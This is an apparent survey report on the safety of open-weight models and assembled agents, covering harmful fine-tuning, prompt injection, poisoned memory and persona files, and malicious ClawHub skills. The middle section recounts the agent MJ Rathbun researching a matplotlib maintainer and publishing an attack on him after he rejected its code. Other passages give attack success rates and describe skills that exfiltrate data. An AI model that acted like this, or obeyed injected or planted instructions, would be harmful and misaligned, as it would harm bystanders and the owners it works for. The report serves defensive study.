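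Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behavior. Removing toxic text has not reliably made it harder to turn models toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. A filter could not have protected the photo archive either, because an agent that tidies files has to know how to delete them.

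### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which would be hard to adapt to harmful uses. A later method called TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. Researchers often report that their own defences of this kind withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred when other teams attack them.

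Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare defences against tampering under the same conditions. Tampering succeeded against all 21 models in their tests, including five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different defence. The harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, come from the StrongREJECT test. The knowledge scores, a proxy for usefulness, come from 560 MMLU-Pro questions.

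Under the most effective attack, the undefended model scored 0.88 for harmfulness and a version defended with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, scored 0.87. The version defended with TAR scored lower, at 0.76, but before any attack it answered only about 18 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part from ignoring the required answer format. CRL looks more useful against accidents. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model averaged 0.26 for harmfulness and the undefended model 0.35, and CRL had not reduced the model's knowledge score.

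The team itself also applied seven defences to three models, using the inventors' default settings. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' knowledge scores below 10 per cent, but malicious fine-tuning still brought average harmfulness to at least 0.70. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed that average by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

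Default settings may not suit every model, so the researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR. After full-strength fine-tuning, every model with a tuned defence still scored at least 0.82. The researchers also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples. Against this attack, Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The weaker attack resembles a plausible accident, in which a hobbyist trains a model briefly on a downloaded dataset that contains a few harmful examples. A defence could therefore be worth including even if it does not stop a determined attacker.

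TamperBench tested only defences meant to preserve refusals, so its results are not evidence against filtering. It is hard to tell how many developers use tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025, but they caution that developers may not document everything they do.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

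Han and Takahashi, who measured the published Llama and Qwen derivatives, also tested a patch for them. In its simplest form, they run the official chat model on harmful and harmless prompts, record its internal states and subtract one average from the other:

r = average state on harmful prompts − average state on harmless prompts

The result, r, is a direction associated with safe behaviour. It is turned into a tiny adapter, in which table B has one column and table A has one row, and attached to derivatives of the same base model without further training.

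In the Llama group, the patch raised resistance to harmful requests by about 8.5 points on average. This exceeded the average loss of 4.9 points and left the models more resistant than the official chat model. The patch hardly changed how often they refused harmless requests, and it did not restore the general ability they had lost. Across the study's four scores, it recovered about 55 per cent of the average loss in the Llama group and 36 per cent in the Qwen group. Gains in safety were more likely to reduce general ability or willingness to answer harmless requests in the Qwen models than in the Llama models.

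Other repair methods have produced better figures. Han and Takahashi cite SafetyLock, whose inventors reported that it cut harmful responses from about 60 per cent to under 1 per cent in models fine-tuned on toxic data. But the inventors had fine-tuned those models themselves. Han and Takahashi worked with other people's models from a public hub, which is closer to an assembler's situation.

Anyone can detach the patch as easily as attach it, so it is mainly useful to someone who wants the model to be safe. Han and Takahashi do not claim that it withstands an attacker who adapts to it or has access to the weights. They also warn that publishing safety directions could help people who want to weaken refusals.

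Repair also needs someone in charge of the modified model, as Hossain and colleagues point out. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can make repair a routine step. When others download the weights, the upstream developer can publish a patch, but the fine-tuner or assembler has to hear about it, apply it and check the result.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot rely on refusals surviving modification can instead measure how dangerous its model would be without them. In worst-case testing, the developer fine-tunes its own model for harm before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such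 a model from scratch.

The team first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did not beat o3 on any cybersecurity test, and neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

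According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. These findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The exercise is good evidence that a skilled team using OpenAI's training methods in 2025 could not make the model much more dangerous than o3, at least as these tests measure danger. Testing the released version would have revealed far less. That version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them.

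However, the result does not set an upper limit on harm. Wallace and colleagues list several changes that could have made the model more capable, including larger training sets, more sophisticated tools and more pretraining on the text that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. A similar test a few years later, with better training methods, could give a worse result for the same weights, which OpenAI can no longer withdraw. They also warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels of capability even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

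The study also casts some doubt on milder forms of filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, however, and Casper and colleagues, who reviewed ten model families, note that developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons. They found reports of tests with deliberate tampering only for gpt-oss.

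### What a developer can promise

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which bear on assembled systems. Researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant training against attackers who use merging or quantisation. They do not know whether larger models need more thorough filtering, or when a model can work out something dangerous from harmless text. No known safeguard both guards against a model looking up harmful information and withstands tampering. Researchers also have not agreed on whether to measure an attacker's effort in training steps, tokens, computing power or something else, which makes developers' claims hard to compare.

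A developer may not recognise its own model after someone modifies it. Watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify a model or its output, can disappear when someone fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model. Most methods for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights assume a single parent, so they would help little with the community merge in the photo archive case.

A developer can vouch for a model only as released. It can state what it left out of the training data, how the model behaved in tests, and how capable the model became when the developer's own staff tried to make it dangerous. It cannot promise that refusals will last, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues expect such defences, at most, to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

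A developer could still make narrower promises about ordinary modifications. It could fine-tune its model on a few common harmless datasets, quantise it to the sizes people usually run at home, and publish the refusal rates and knowledge scores for each version. These results would not cover every derivative, but a hobbyist would learn more from them than from a score for the unmodified model.

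## What tools, memory and standing instructions do to a model's behaviour

A model can behave differently even if nobody touches its weights. A language model picks each word by calculating how likely it is to follow the context, meaning all the text that the model is processing at that moment. In a chat, the context consists of the provider's instructions and the conversation. In an assembled agent, it also includes the persona file, the memory file, descriptions of the tools, the results of earlier actions, and any emails or web pages that the agent has opened. If θ stands for the weights and y for the model's next step, the model draws y from

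P_θ(y | instructions, persona, memory, tools, retrieved text, request)

A developer's safety test measures this for one particular set of items after the bar. The assembler then replaces nearly all of them.

### Tools

Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often comply when given the same aim as a task to carry out with tools, according to research cited in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026). An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

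The MOSAIC method lets an agent write out a safety check before it acts and gives it a tool for refusing a task. The researchers added both to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without any training. They also trained four open-weight models to use them. In this training, another language model compared two attempts at a task, and the attempt it judged safer and more appropriate was rewarded.

They tested the agents on AgentHarm, a set of 440 harmful tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment, each with a harmless counterpart of similar complexity. A second benchmark measured how often the agents obeyed instructions that an attacker had inserted, either in the user's request (direct injection) or in something a tool returned (indirect injection). The table gives the rates before and after.

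| Model | Change | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Obeyed direct injections | Obeyed indirect injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Check and refusal tool added | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | 76% → 21% | 67% → 27% |
| GPT-5 | Check and refusal tool added | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | 42% → 26% | 3% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MOSAIC training | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% |
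| Qwen3-4B | MOSAIC training | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4 | MOSAIC training | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | MOSAIC training | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 30% → 18% |

The first two rows show how much the surroundings matter, since the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not change, but the zeros probably exaggerate the effect. Without the additions, GPT-5 scored 0.68 out of 1 for completing the harmless tasks but only 0.11 on the harmful ones, so it must often have stopped short in ways that did not count as a refusal. The additions lowered its harm score only from 0.11 to 0.06, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

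Phi-4, a Microsoft model, became less safe on most measures. Before training, it refused 43 per cent of harmless tasks. Training made it more useful but also more likely to carry out harmful tasks and follow injected instructions. Because the training changed Phi-4's weights, this result is not evidence that adding a safety check and a refusal tool would by itself make a model less safe. Some of the drop in safety could also be due to chance, because the researchers trained Phi-4 only once. When they repeated the Qwen2.5-7B training six times with identical settings, the refusal rate for harmful tasks ranged from 75 to 94 per cent.

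The framework an assembler uses partly determines whether the model refuses harmful tasks. In one experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B model refused 87 per cent of harmful tasks when trained with both a refusal tool and a written safety check, but 59 per cent when trained without the check. The check is only text the model generates, however, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the agent's next action may not follow from it.

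### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Indirect injections work because a model receives its owner's instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably tell which instructions matter by where they came from. He named the problem prompt injection, after an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer, because an agent that reads email will read whatever a stranger sends it. Willison also describes a demonstration in which white text on a white background in a PDF could make an agent in Notion, a note-taking service, send out a client list.

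Small open-weight models appear much more vulnerable to indirect injections than the best hosted models. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, before any additions or training, GPT-5 followed 3 per cent of the injections and the open-weight models followed between 28 and 46 per cent. GPT-4o, which is also hosted, followed 67 per cent, so hosting alone does not protect a model.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compares six agent frameworks. Between 16 and 55 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the framework, and 19 per cent succeeded against OpenClaw. Different underlying models could account for some of that range. Attacks succeeded most often in their early stages, such as finding out what a system contained, and less often when they tried to send data out or destroy it.

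In a benchmark cited by Chen and colleagues, OpenClaw's built-in defences stopped only 17 per cent of 47 attacks, which is almost the opposite result. Each result could be accurate for the attacks that team chose, but it is not a good estimate of the risk to a particular assembler.

### Memory and persona files

An injected instruction normally disappears when a session ends. If the agent saves it to a memory or persona file, it comes back in every later session that loads the file.

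In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a working OpenClaw agent with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe, and the files on a Mac Mini. Each of their 12 scenarios could end in a harmful action, such as leaking financial data, issuing an unauthorised refund or deleting files. They first planted misleading content, in most cases through an ordinary-looking message that led the agent to edit its own files. Then, usually in a new session, they sent a request that could trigger the harm. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and checked the outcome, for example by seeing whether an email had arrived.

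The table shows how often each model took the harmful action. The last row covers skills with hidden instructions or code.

| What the researchers planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| False memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Altered persona, owner profile or rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
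| Harmful skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

A false memory works by making a harmful request look routine. If the memory file records that the owner regularly approves a certain kind of refund, the agent has less reason to question the next one. The models accepted 87.5 to 100 per cent of the false memories they were asked to save, and 65 to 96 per cent of the changes to persona and rules.

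Experienced security researchers wrote each attack by hand, so these rates measure what people who know OpenClaw well can achieve, not how often attacks happen. The first row is more relevant to an assembler whom nobody is targeting. With nothing planted, the agents still took the harmful action about a quarter of the time without asking.

An agent's own mistake can persist in the same way as a planted false memory. If an agent wrongly concludes that a folder contains only duplicates and saves that conclusion, it will start later sessions with the false belief. Wang and colleagues planted their false memories on purpose, so their experiment does not show how often agents save their own mistakes. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most research on OpenClaw looks at one kind of attack or one component, and that risks across an agent's whole life remain underexplored.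 The defences it lists include a filter that screens memories by how far the agent should trust them. This filter still needs testing outside the field its inventors studied.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding protective text to Claude Sonnet 4.5's files. With nothing planted, rules such as "confirm before acting on external systems" cut the rate of harmful actions from 26.7 to 13.3 per cent, but with a false memory in place the rate was still 55 per cent. Adding relevant facts to the memory file, such as that refunds are irreversible, worked better, with rates of 8.3 per cent with nothing planted and 35.8 per cent with a false memory.

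The best defence was a security skill that took the agent through a checklist before each action. It reduced the rate of harmful actions to 1.7 per cent with nothing planted, 17.5 per cent with a false memory and 9.2 per cent with an altered persona or rules. The rate was still 63.8 per cent with harmful skills, because a skill's code can run without the model reading it. The security skill also had to be loaded at the start of each session. Installing it alone made little difference, because the agent did not use it unprompted.

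Finally, the researchers told the agents to be cautious about changing their own files and to wait for the owner's approval. The share of planted changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but the share of legitimate updates that did so also fell, from 100 to about 6 per cent. Learning about its owner without supervision makes an agent both convenient and easy to mislead. If the agent waits for approval, the owner can still approve the good updates one by one, but has to recognise the bad ones.

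### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A persona file can affect other people even if no outsider has tampered with it. In February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh while following a persona file that its operator, and perhaps the agent itself, had written.

Volunteers like Shambaugh maintain Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. The agent submitted a small speed improvement for a task that, as Willison noted, was labelled "Good first issue". The maintainers had reserved the task for new programmers to practise on, and they require every contribution to involve a human who understands the change. Shambaugh closed the request. He later explained on his blog, The Shamblog, that the maintainers would not have accepted the code from anyone, because the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running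 the code.

The agent went through Shambaugh's record of contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In extracts on The Shamblog, the agent accuses him of prejudice and claims that he felt threatened by an AI that could do his work. In a second post, the agent listed lessons it had learned, including "Fight back". It later apologised but left the attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

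Shambaugh's best evidence that the agent acted alone is its activity log. According to his third post on The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is strong evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent the agent a message during that time.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in his fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to set its own reminders, and to blog often, so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages. The blog that carried the attack was therefore part of the assignment. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their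 only response to the criticism was to tell the agent "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The persona file included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and support free speech, along with a rule against what happened. "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Such a vague rule would have been easy to reconcile with instructions never to back down when right, especially if the model treated the rejection as unjust.

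Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others. The line calling the agent a programming god has a spelling mistake typical of a person, while much of the rest reads like AI writing. The operator also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up ideas there. All of this depends on the word of someone Shambaugh cannot identify. The agent had posted nearly the same file itself, which supports the operator's account, but whoever controlled the agent could have arranged that too.

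Shambaugh writes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack through their own websites. If so, the case shows how differently models can behave as agents, but it is a poor test of the persona file. Nobody can repeat the case with a milder file without knowing which of the operator's models wrote the attack.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw about the attack took the agent's side, mostly where people had been sent straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story in an article containing quotations from him that an AI had invented. It withdrew the article and apologised. Shambaugh had the time and expertise to publish a reply on the day of the attack, which many people would not have. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

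404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar episode, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

A component is safe only under certain assumptions about its surroundings. Engineers have long dealt with this through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component comes with a conditional promise:

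if the surroundings satisfy A, the component guarantees G

The guarantees for a system's components all hold only if the assumptions behind them remain true once the components are connected. Suppose a model is guaranteed not to reveal private data as long as every instruction it receives comes from its owner, and an email tool is guaranteed to deliver each message accurately. When a stranger emails an instruction, the tool delivers it as guaranteed, but the instruction did not come from the owner, so the model's guarantee no longer applies. Neither component has malfunctioned, and testing each one separately would not have revealed the problem.

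Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known example of a dangerous combination of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Any two of these can cause trouble, but an attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection.

| What the agent has | Can an attacker use it to steal the owner's data? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
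| Private data and untrusted text | No, because the agent cannot send anything out | It may give false answers or damage files |
| Private data and a way to send | No, because the attacker cannot reach the agent | It may send something to the wrong person by mistake |
| Untrusted text and a way to send | No, because the agent has no private data | It may send spam or publish an attack on someone |
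| All three | Yes | All of the above |

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this kind of argument in mathematical form. A system starts with a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. With p for private data, u for untrusted text and s for a way to send, the trifecta needs one rule:

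{p, u, s} → leak

Then cl({p, u}) = {p, u}, and the other two pairs also produce nothing new, but cl({p, u, s}) = {p, u, s, leak}. If one component supplies p and u and another supplies s, each passes a test for leaks, but the two together fail it. Adding a capability can never shrink the closure. An assembler who installs a new skill has to check the whole system again, because checking the skill alone would miss what it makes possible in combination with the rest.

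Spera, who works for a company with a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new, and security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. He also found that 42.6 per cent of 900 multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such dependencies are therefore common, but most are as harmless as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

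*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a related argument about certifying agents one at a time. Suppose that agents α₁ and α₂ can each work with β₁ or β₂. The mixed pairs, α₁ with β₂ and α₂ with β₁, are always safe, but α₁ with β₁ is not. A certifier who approves every agent that belongs to a safe pair must approve all four, including both halves of the unsafe pair. Rejecting α₁ or β₁ would prevent this, but would also ban a safe pair. A monitor that could read every agent's context could treat them as one system, but the paper points out that agents often belong to different parties.

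*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed in an early experiment that two models together can do harmful work that each usually fails to do alone. The task was to write working programs with deliberate security flaws. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused, and Meta's Llama 2 70B was willing but usually not good enough at programming. Neither succeeded in more than about 3 per cent of 300 cases. When Claude did the difficult but harmless part of the work and Llama did the rest, they succeeded in 43 per cent. The size of the effect depended on the weaker model. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24 per cent of cases alone and 50 per cent with Claude's help. GPT-4 graded the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3 to 43 per cent.

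Jones and colleagues studied deliberate misuse, but their result also applies to a home system that sends different steps of a task to different models. A model that refuses harmful requests can still contribute to harm if the step it receives looks harmless.

### Whether permissions and isolation restore the guarantee

But an assembler can enforce the assumptions. If the software prevents an agent from sending anything out, the agent cannot leak data, whatever its model, memory or skills do. In Spera's terms, this removes s from the set. Willison thinks removing one of the three is the only reliable protection, and the ability to send is usually the easiest to give up.

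The reply is largely correct, and some companies have acted on it. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outbound requests. Willison likes it because it applies fixed rules instead of relying on an AI that an attacker might also fool. The mode does not stop injected text from distorting ChatGPT's answers, as expected when an agent still has access to private data and untrusted text.

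It is hard to find every way data can leave a system. Spera proves that a computer can calculate the closure quickly, but only if someone has listed all the rules. Willison has collected several cases in which a company missed a way out. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor found that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork could contact only approved sites, but Anthropic's own service was on the approved list. In July, Ayush Paul used a chain of links to get Claude's chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, despite rules designed to prevent this. Anthropic has since closed that gap. An assembler who combines a framework with skills by several authors has more possible ways out to find, and no security team to look for them.

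Another option is to have software judge each action as it comes up. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, does this in a setting called auto mode, which became the default on most plans in August 2026. According to Willison, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. They also covered only 72 scenarios, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might succeed more often. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of setting up a project. The test result is for a recent Anthropic model in Anthropic's own software, so someone who runs a community merge in OpenClaw cannot assume the same protection.

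Asking a person to approve each action can fail to stop dangerous ones. Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid developers in which one approval request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. People who have clicked "approve" many times tend to stop reading the requests. Confirmation prompts therefore work best when they appear rarely, for instance only before the agent deletes or publishes something.

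Permissions also cannot prevent an agent from misusing an ability it is supposed to have. Running MJ Rathbun on an isolated machine did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent harmed him by blogging, which it was allowed to do and its operator had asked for.

The two harms in the photo archive case differ in the same way. Giving the agent read-only access to the relative's archive would have made the deletion impossible, whichever component was at fault. The false accusation is harder to prevent, because the assembler installed the posting skill so that the agent could publish. The assembler could require approval for every post, but would then have to read each one and notice that the accusation was false.

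## Skill and plugin marketplaces

Assemblers usually get skills from a marketplace such as ClawHub. The marketplace is a natural place to catch dangerous skills because every skill it offers passes through it before reaching a user. But ClawHub did very little checking when attackers began using it in late January 2026.

### From upload to installation

At that time, publishing on ClawHub required only a week-old GitHub account, according to *ASTELD* (2026). OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found no sign that anyone scanned the uploads, although many of the malicious instructions were in plain text in a skill's first paragraph. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who later became OpenClaw's lead security adviser, published a malicious skill as a test, and 16 developers in seven countries downloaded it within eight hours, according to Paubox's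 *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users*.

One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386 malicious skills that OpenSourceMalware counted. Many were copies of each other, including 28 versions of an "auto-updater" whose names differed only in a few random characters. ClawHub could have blocked these without understanding what they did, for instance by limiting how many skills one account could publish in a day.

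ClawHub's rankings then helped the malicious skills spread. The hightower6eu account's skills had nearly 7,000 downloads by early February, and some were among the most downloaded on the site. *From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026) reported that the top-downloaded skill at the time, a tool for Twitter, led users to malware. Another malicious skill appeared on ClawHub's front page, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. The number of victims was probably lower than the number of downloads, since some of the people downloading were probably researchers and others may not have followed the instructions. But a high ranking matters a great deal because attention on the site is so uneven. In the snapshot that Chen and colleagues studied in March, the median skill had 265 downloads and the top 5 per cent had about 2,600 or more.

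*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3 per cent contained instructions for the user or the agent to install another program first. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes a campaign in which that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

The user assembling the system was the last person who could have checked a skill before it was installed. OpenClaw's documentation, as Tom's Hardware noted, warned that installing a skill amounts to letting its author run code on the computer. But few people expect a page of instructions to give its author that access, and sometimes the agent installs the skill itself. If a request is loosely worded, the agent can choose the wrong skill name, which an attacker may have already registered.

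Researchers reported this problem to ClawHub, and its reply of 16 May 2026 appears in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). ClawHub wrote that an assistant choosing the wrong name is a matter for the assistant's software, while a malicious skill that got past ClawHub's checks would be a flaw in the marketplace. But it was considering whether to reserve the riskiest names and have agents look up a skill's details before installing it.

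### Running and updating

A malicious software package usually acts when someone installs it, but a malicious skill acts while the agent is working on a task, so its author can present a theft as part of that task. *MalSkillBench* gives the example of a skill that describes reading the user's passwords as setting up authentication. The agent follows such instructions with whatever permissions the assembler has given it, including access to logged-in accounts. ClawHub cannot see this happen. Only the framework or the assembler could stop it at this point, and OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default.

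A skill can also change after people come to trust it. Chen and colleagues traced the version histories of 18,682 skills, using automated security warnings to decide which versions were risky. 9,040 skills were risky from the first version, and only 35 became risky later. Half of those 35 did so within about an hour of their first release. Scanning new skills would therefore catch nearly all the risky ones that scanners can recognise, but catching the rest would require scanning updates too.

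These figures cover changes to a skill's own files, but a publisher can change a skill's behaviour without editing those files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a financial advice skill called money-radar that fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website each time it ran. The publisher could change what every installed copy recommended by editing that list. Scanning the skill again would not detect the change, and an assembler who refused all updates would still get the new recommendations.

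### Why a skill is harder to vet than ordinary code

Traditional malware scanners look for known malicious files and dangerous patterns in code, but a skill can do harm through written instructions alone, without exploiting a software flaw, because the agent follows them. The money-radar skill told the agent always to use the publisher's referral links, which earned the publisher money and turned the agent's advice into advertising. Another skill that Unit 42 found had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, and outside buyers could have mistaken the activity for real demand.

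The harm can also lie in the combination of text and code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill that tells the agent to run a backup script after editing a presentation. The script sends the file to a stranger's server. The instruction looks routine to someone who reads only the text, and the upload can look routine to someone who reads only the code, because many legitimate scripts upload files. A reviewer has to read both and judge whether the user would expect the upload.

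Language models can make such judgements better than fixed rules can. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. In one dataset, where the attacks were written mostly in plain language, Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5 per cent of the malicious skills with its rules alone and 96.8 per cent with a language model added.

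The detectors also flagged harmless skills. One skill that makes phone calls for its user was flagged for sending its access key to the company that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. Another contained the instruction "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3". Phase 3 was the next step of the task, but a detector flagged the instruction as an attempt to bypass the user's consent.

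A detector that recognised every malicious skill would still miss skills that do damage unintentionally. Yang and colleagues classed a skill as "risky" if it had a legitimate purpose but could cause harm, and left such skills out of their tests because the detectors have no separate category for them. The photo skill in the hypothetical case would probably count as risky. Its author may have meant well in telling the agent to clear out duplicates, but the agent may still have deleted the only copy of a picture.

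### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates for ClawHub range from less than 1 per cent to nearly half, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

OpenSourceMalware searched for malicious skills, so there is no total to compare its count with. Koi audited every skill on the site with help from an OpenClaw agent, and a researcher checked each finding. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives a percentage but not the number of skills it is based on. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, checked skills against a standard list of security risks in language model applications. Chen and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and Nanyang Technological University, counted every skill that had ever received a warning from the automated checks they used. Zhao and colleagues used software to pick out 2,473 suspicious skills,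 ran them in isolation and then reviewed them by hand. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, reported ClawHub's own verdicts, nearly all of which came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Study | Skills as of (2026) | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | Early February | No fixed sample | Malicious skills found by searching | 386 |
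| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 (about 8%) |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | Not given | Skills with malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 18 March | 21,420 of about 37,200 listed | Skills with any risk warning | 9,837 (45.9%) |
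| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 66,157 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 627 (0.9%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | Automated verdicts of "malicious" | 206 (0.3%) |

The share of skills counted as unsafe can vary almost twentyfold depending on the definition alone. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. About 37 per cent had at least one security problem, 13 per cent had a critical one, and 2 per cent carried a confirmed malicious payload. The figure of 45.9 per cent from Chen and colleagues also counts skills with at least one security problem, and they caution that a warning does not imply bad intent.

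Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but their share of the marketplace fell from about 12 to 8 per cent because the marketplace nearly quadrupled. Later papers repeat shares that do not fit these totals. *SkillGate* (2026) gives 1,184 malicious skills as roughly 20 per cent of the marketplace, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives the same percentage for a count of just over 800.

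Duplicates inflate the numbers further. When Yang and colleagues removed them from the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, 193 remained. They read these and judged 148 clearly malicious. Experts can also disagree on whether a skill's author meant harm. Liu and colleagues had confirmed 157 skills as malicious in a collection of 98,380 from several sources, but when Yang and colleagues reviewed those 157, they agreed about only 95.

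The count by Zhao and colleagues may be too high for April. Two publishers account for 552 of their 627 malicious skills, and OpenSourceMalware had already listed the account of one, hightower6eu, as deleted in early February. The snapshot may have included skills from ClawHub's public copy on GitHub, which kept skills that the marketplace had removed. Without the two publishers, 75 malicious skills remain, or about 0.1 per cent.

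The share of ClawHub skills that were deliberately malicious therefore probably fell from around 10 per cent in early February to below 1 per cent by spring. An assembler's risk of installing one could be higher or lower than that, since it depends on which skills the site shows people and which ones they choose.

### Whether scanning and removal worked

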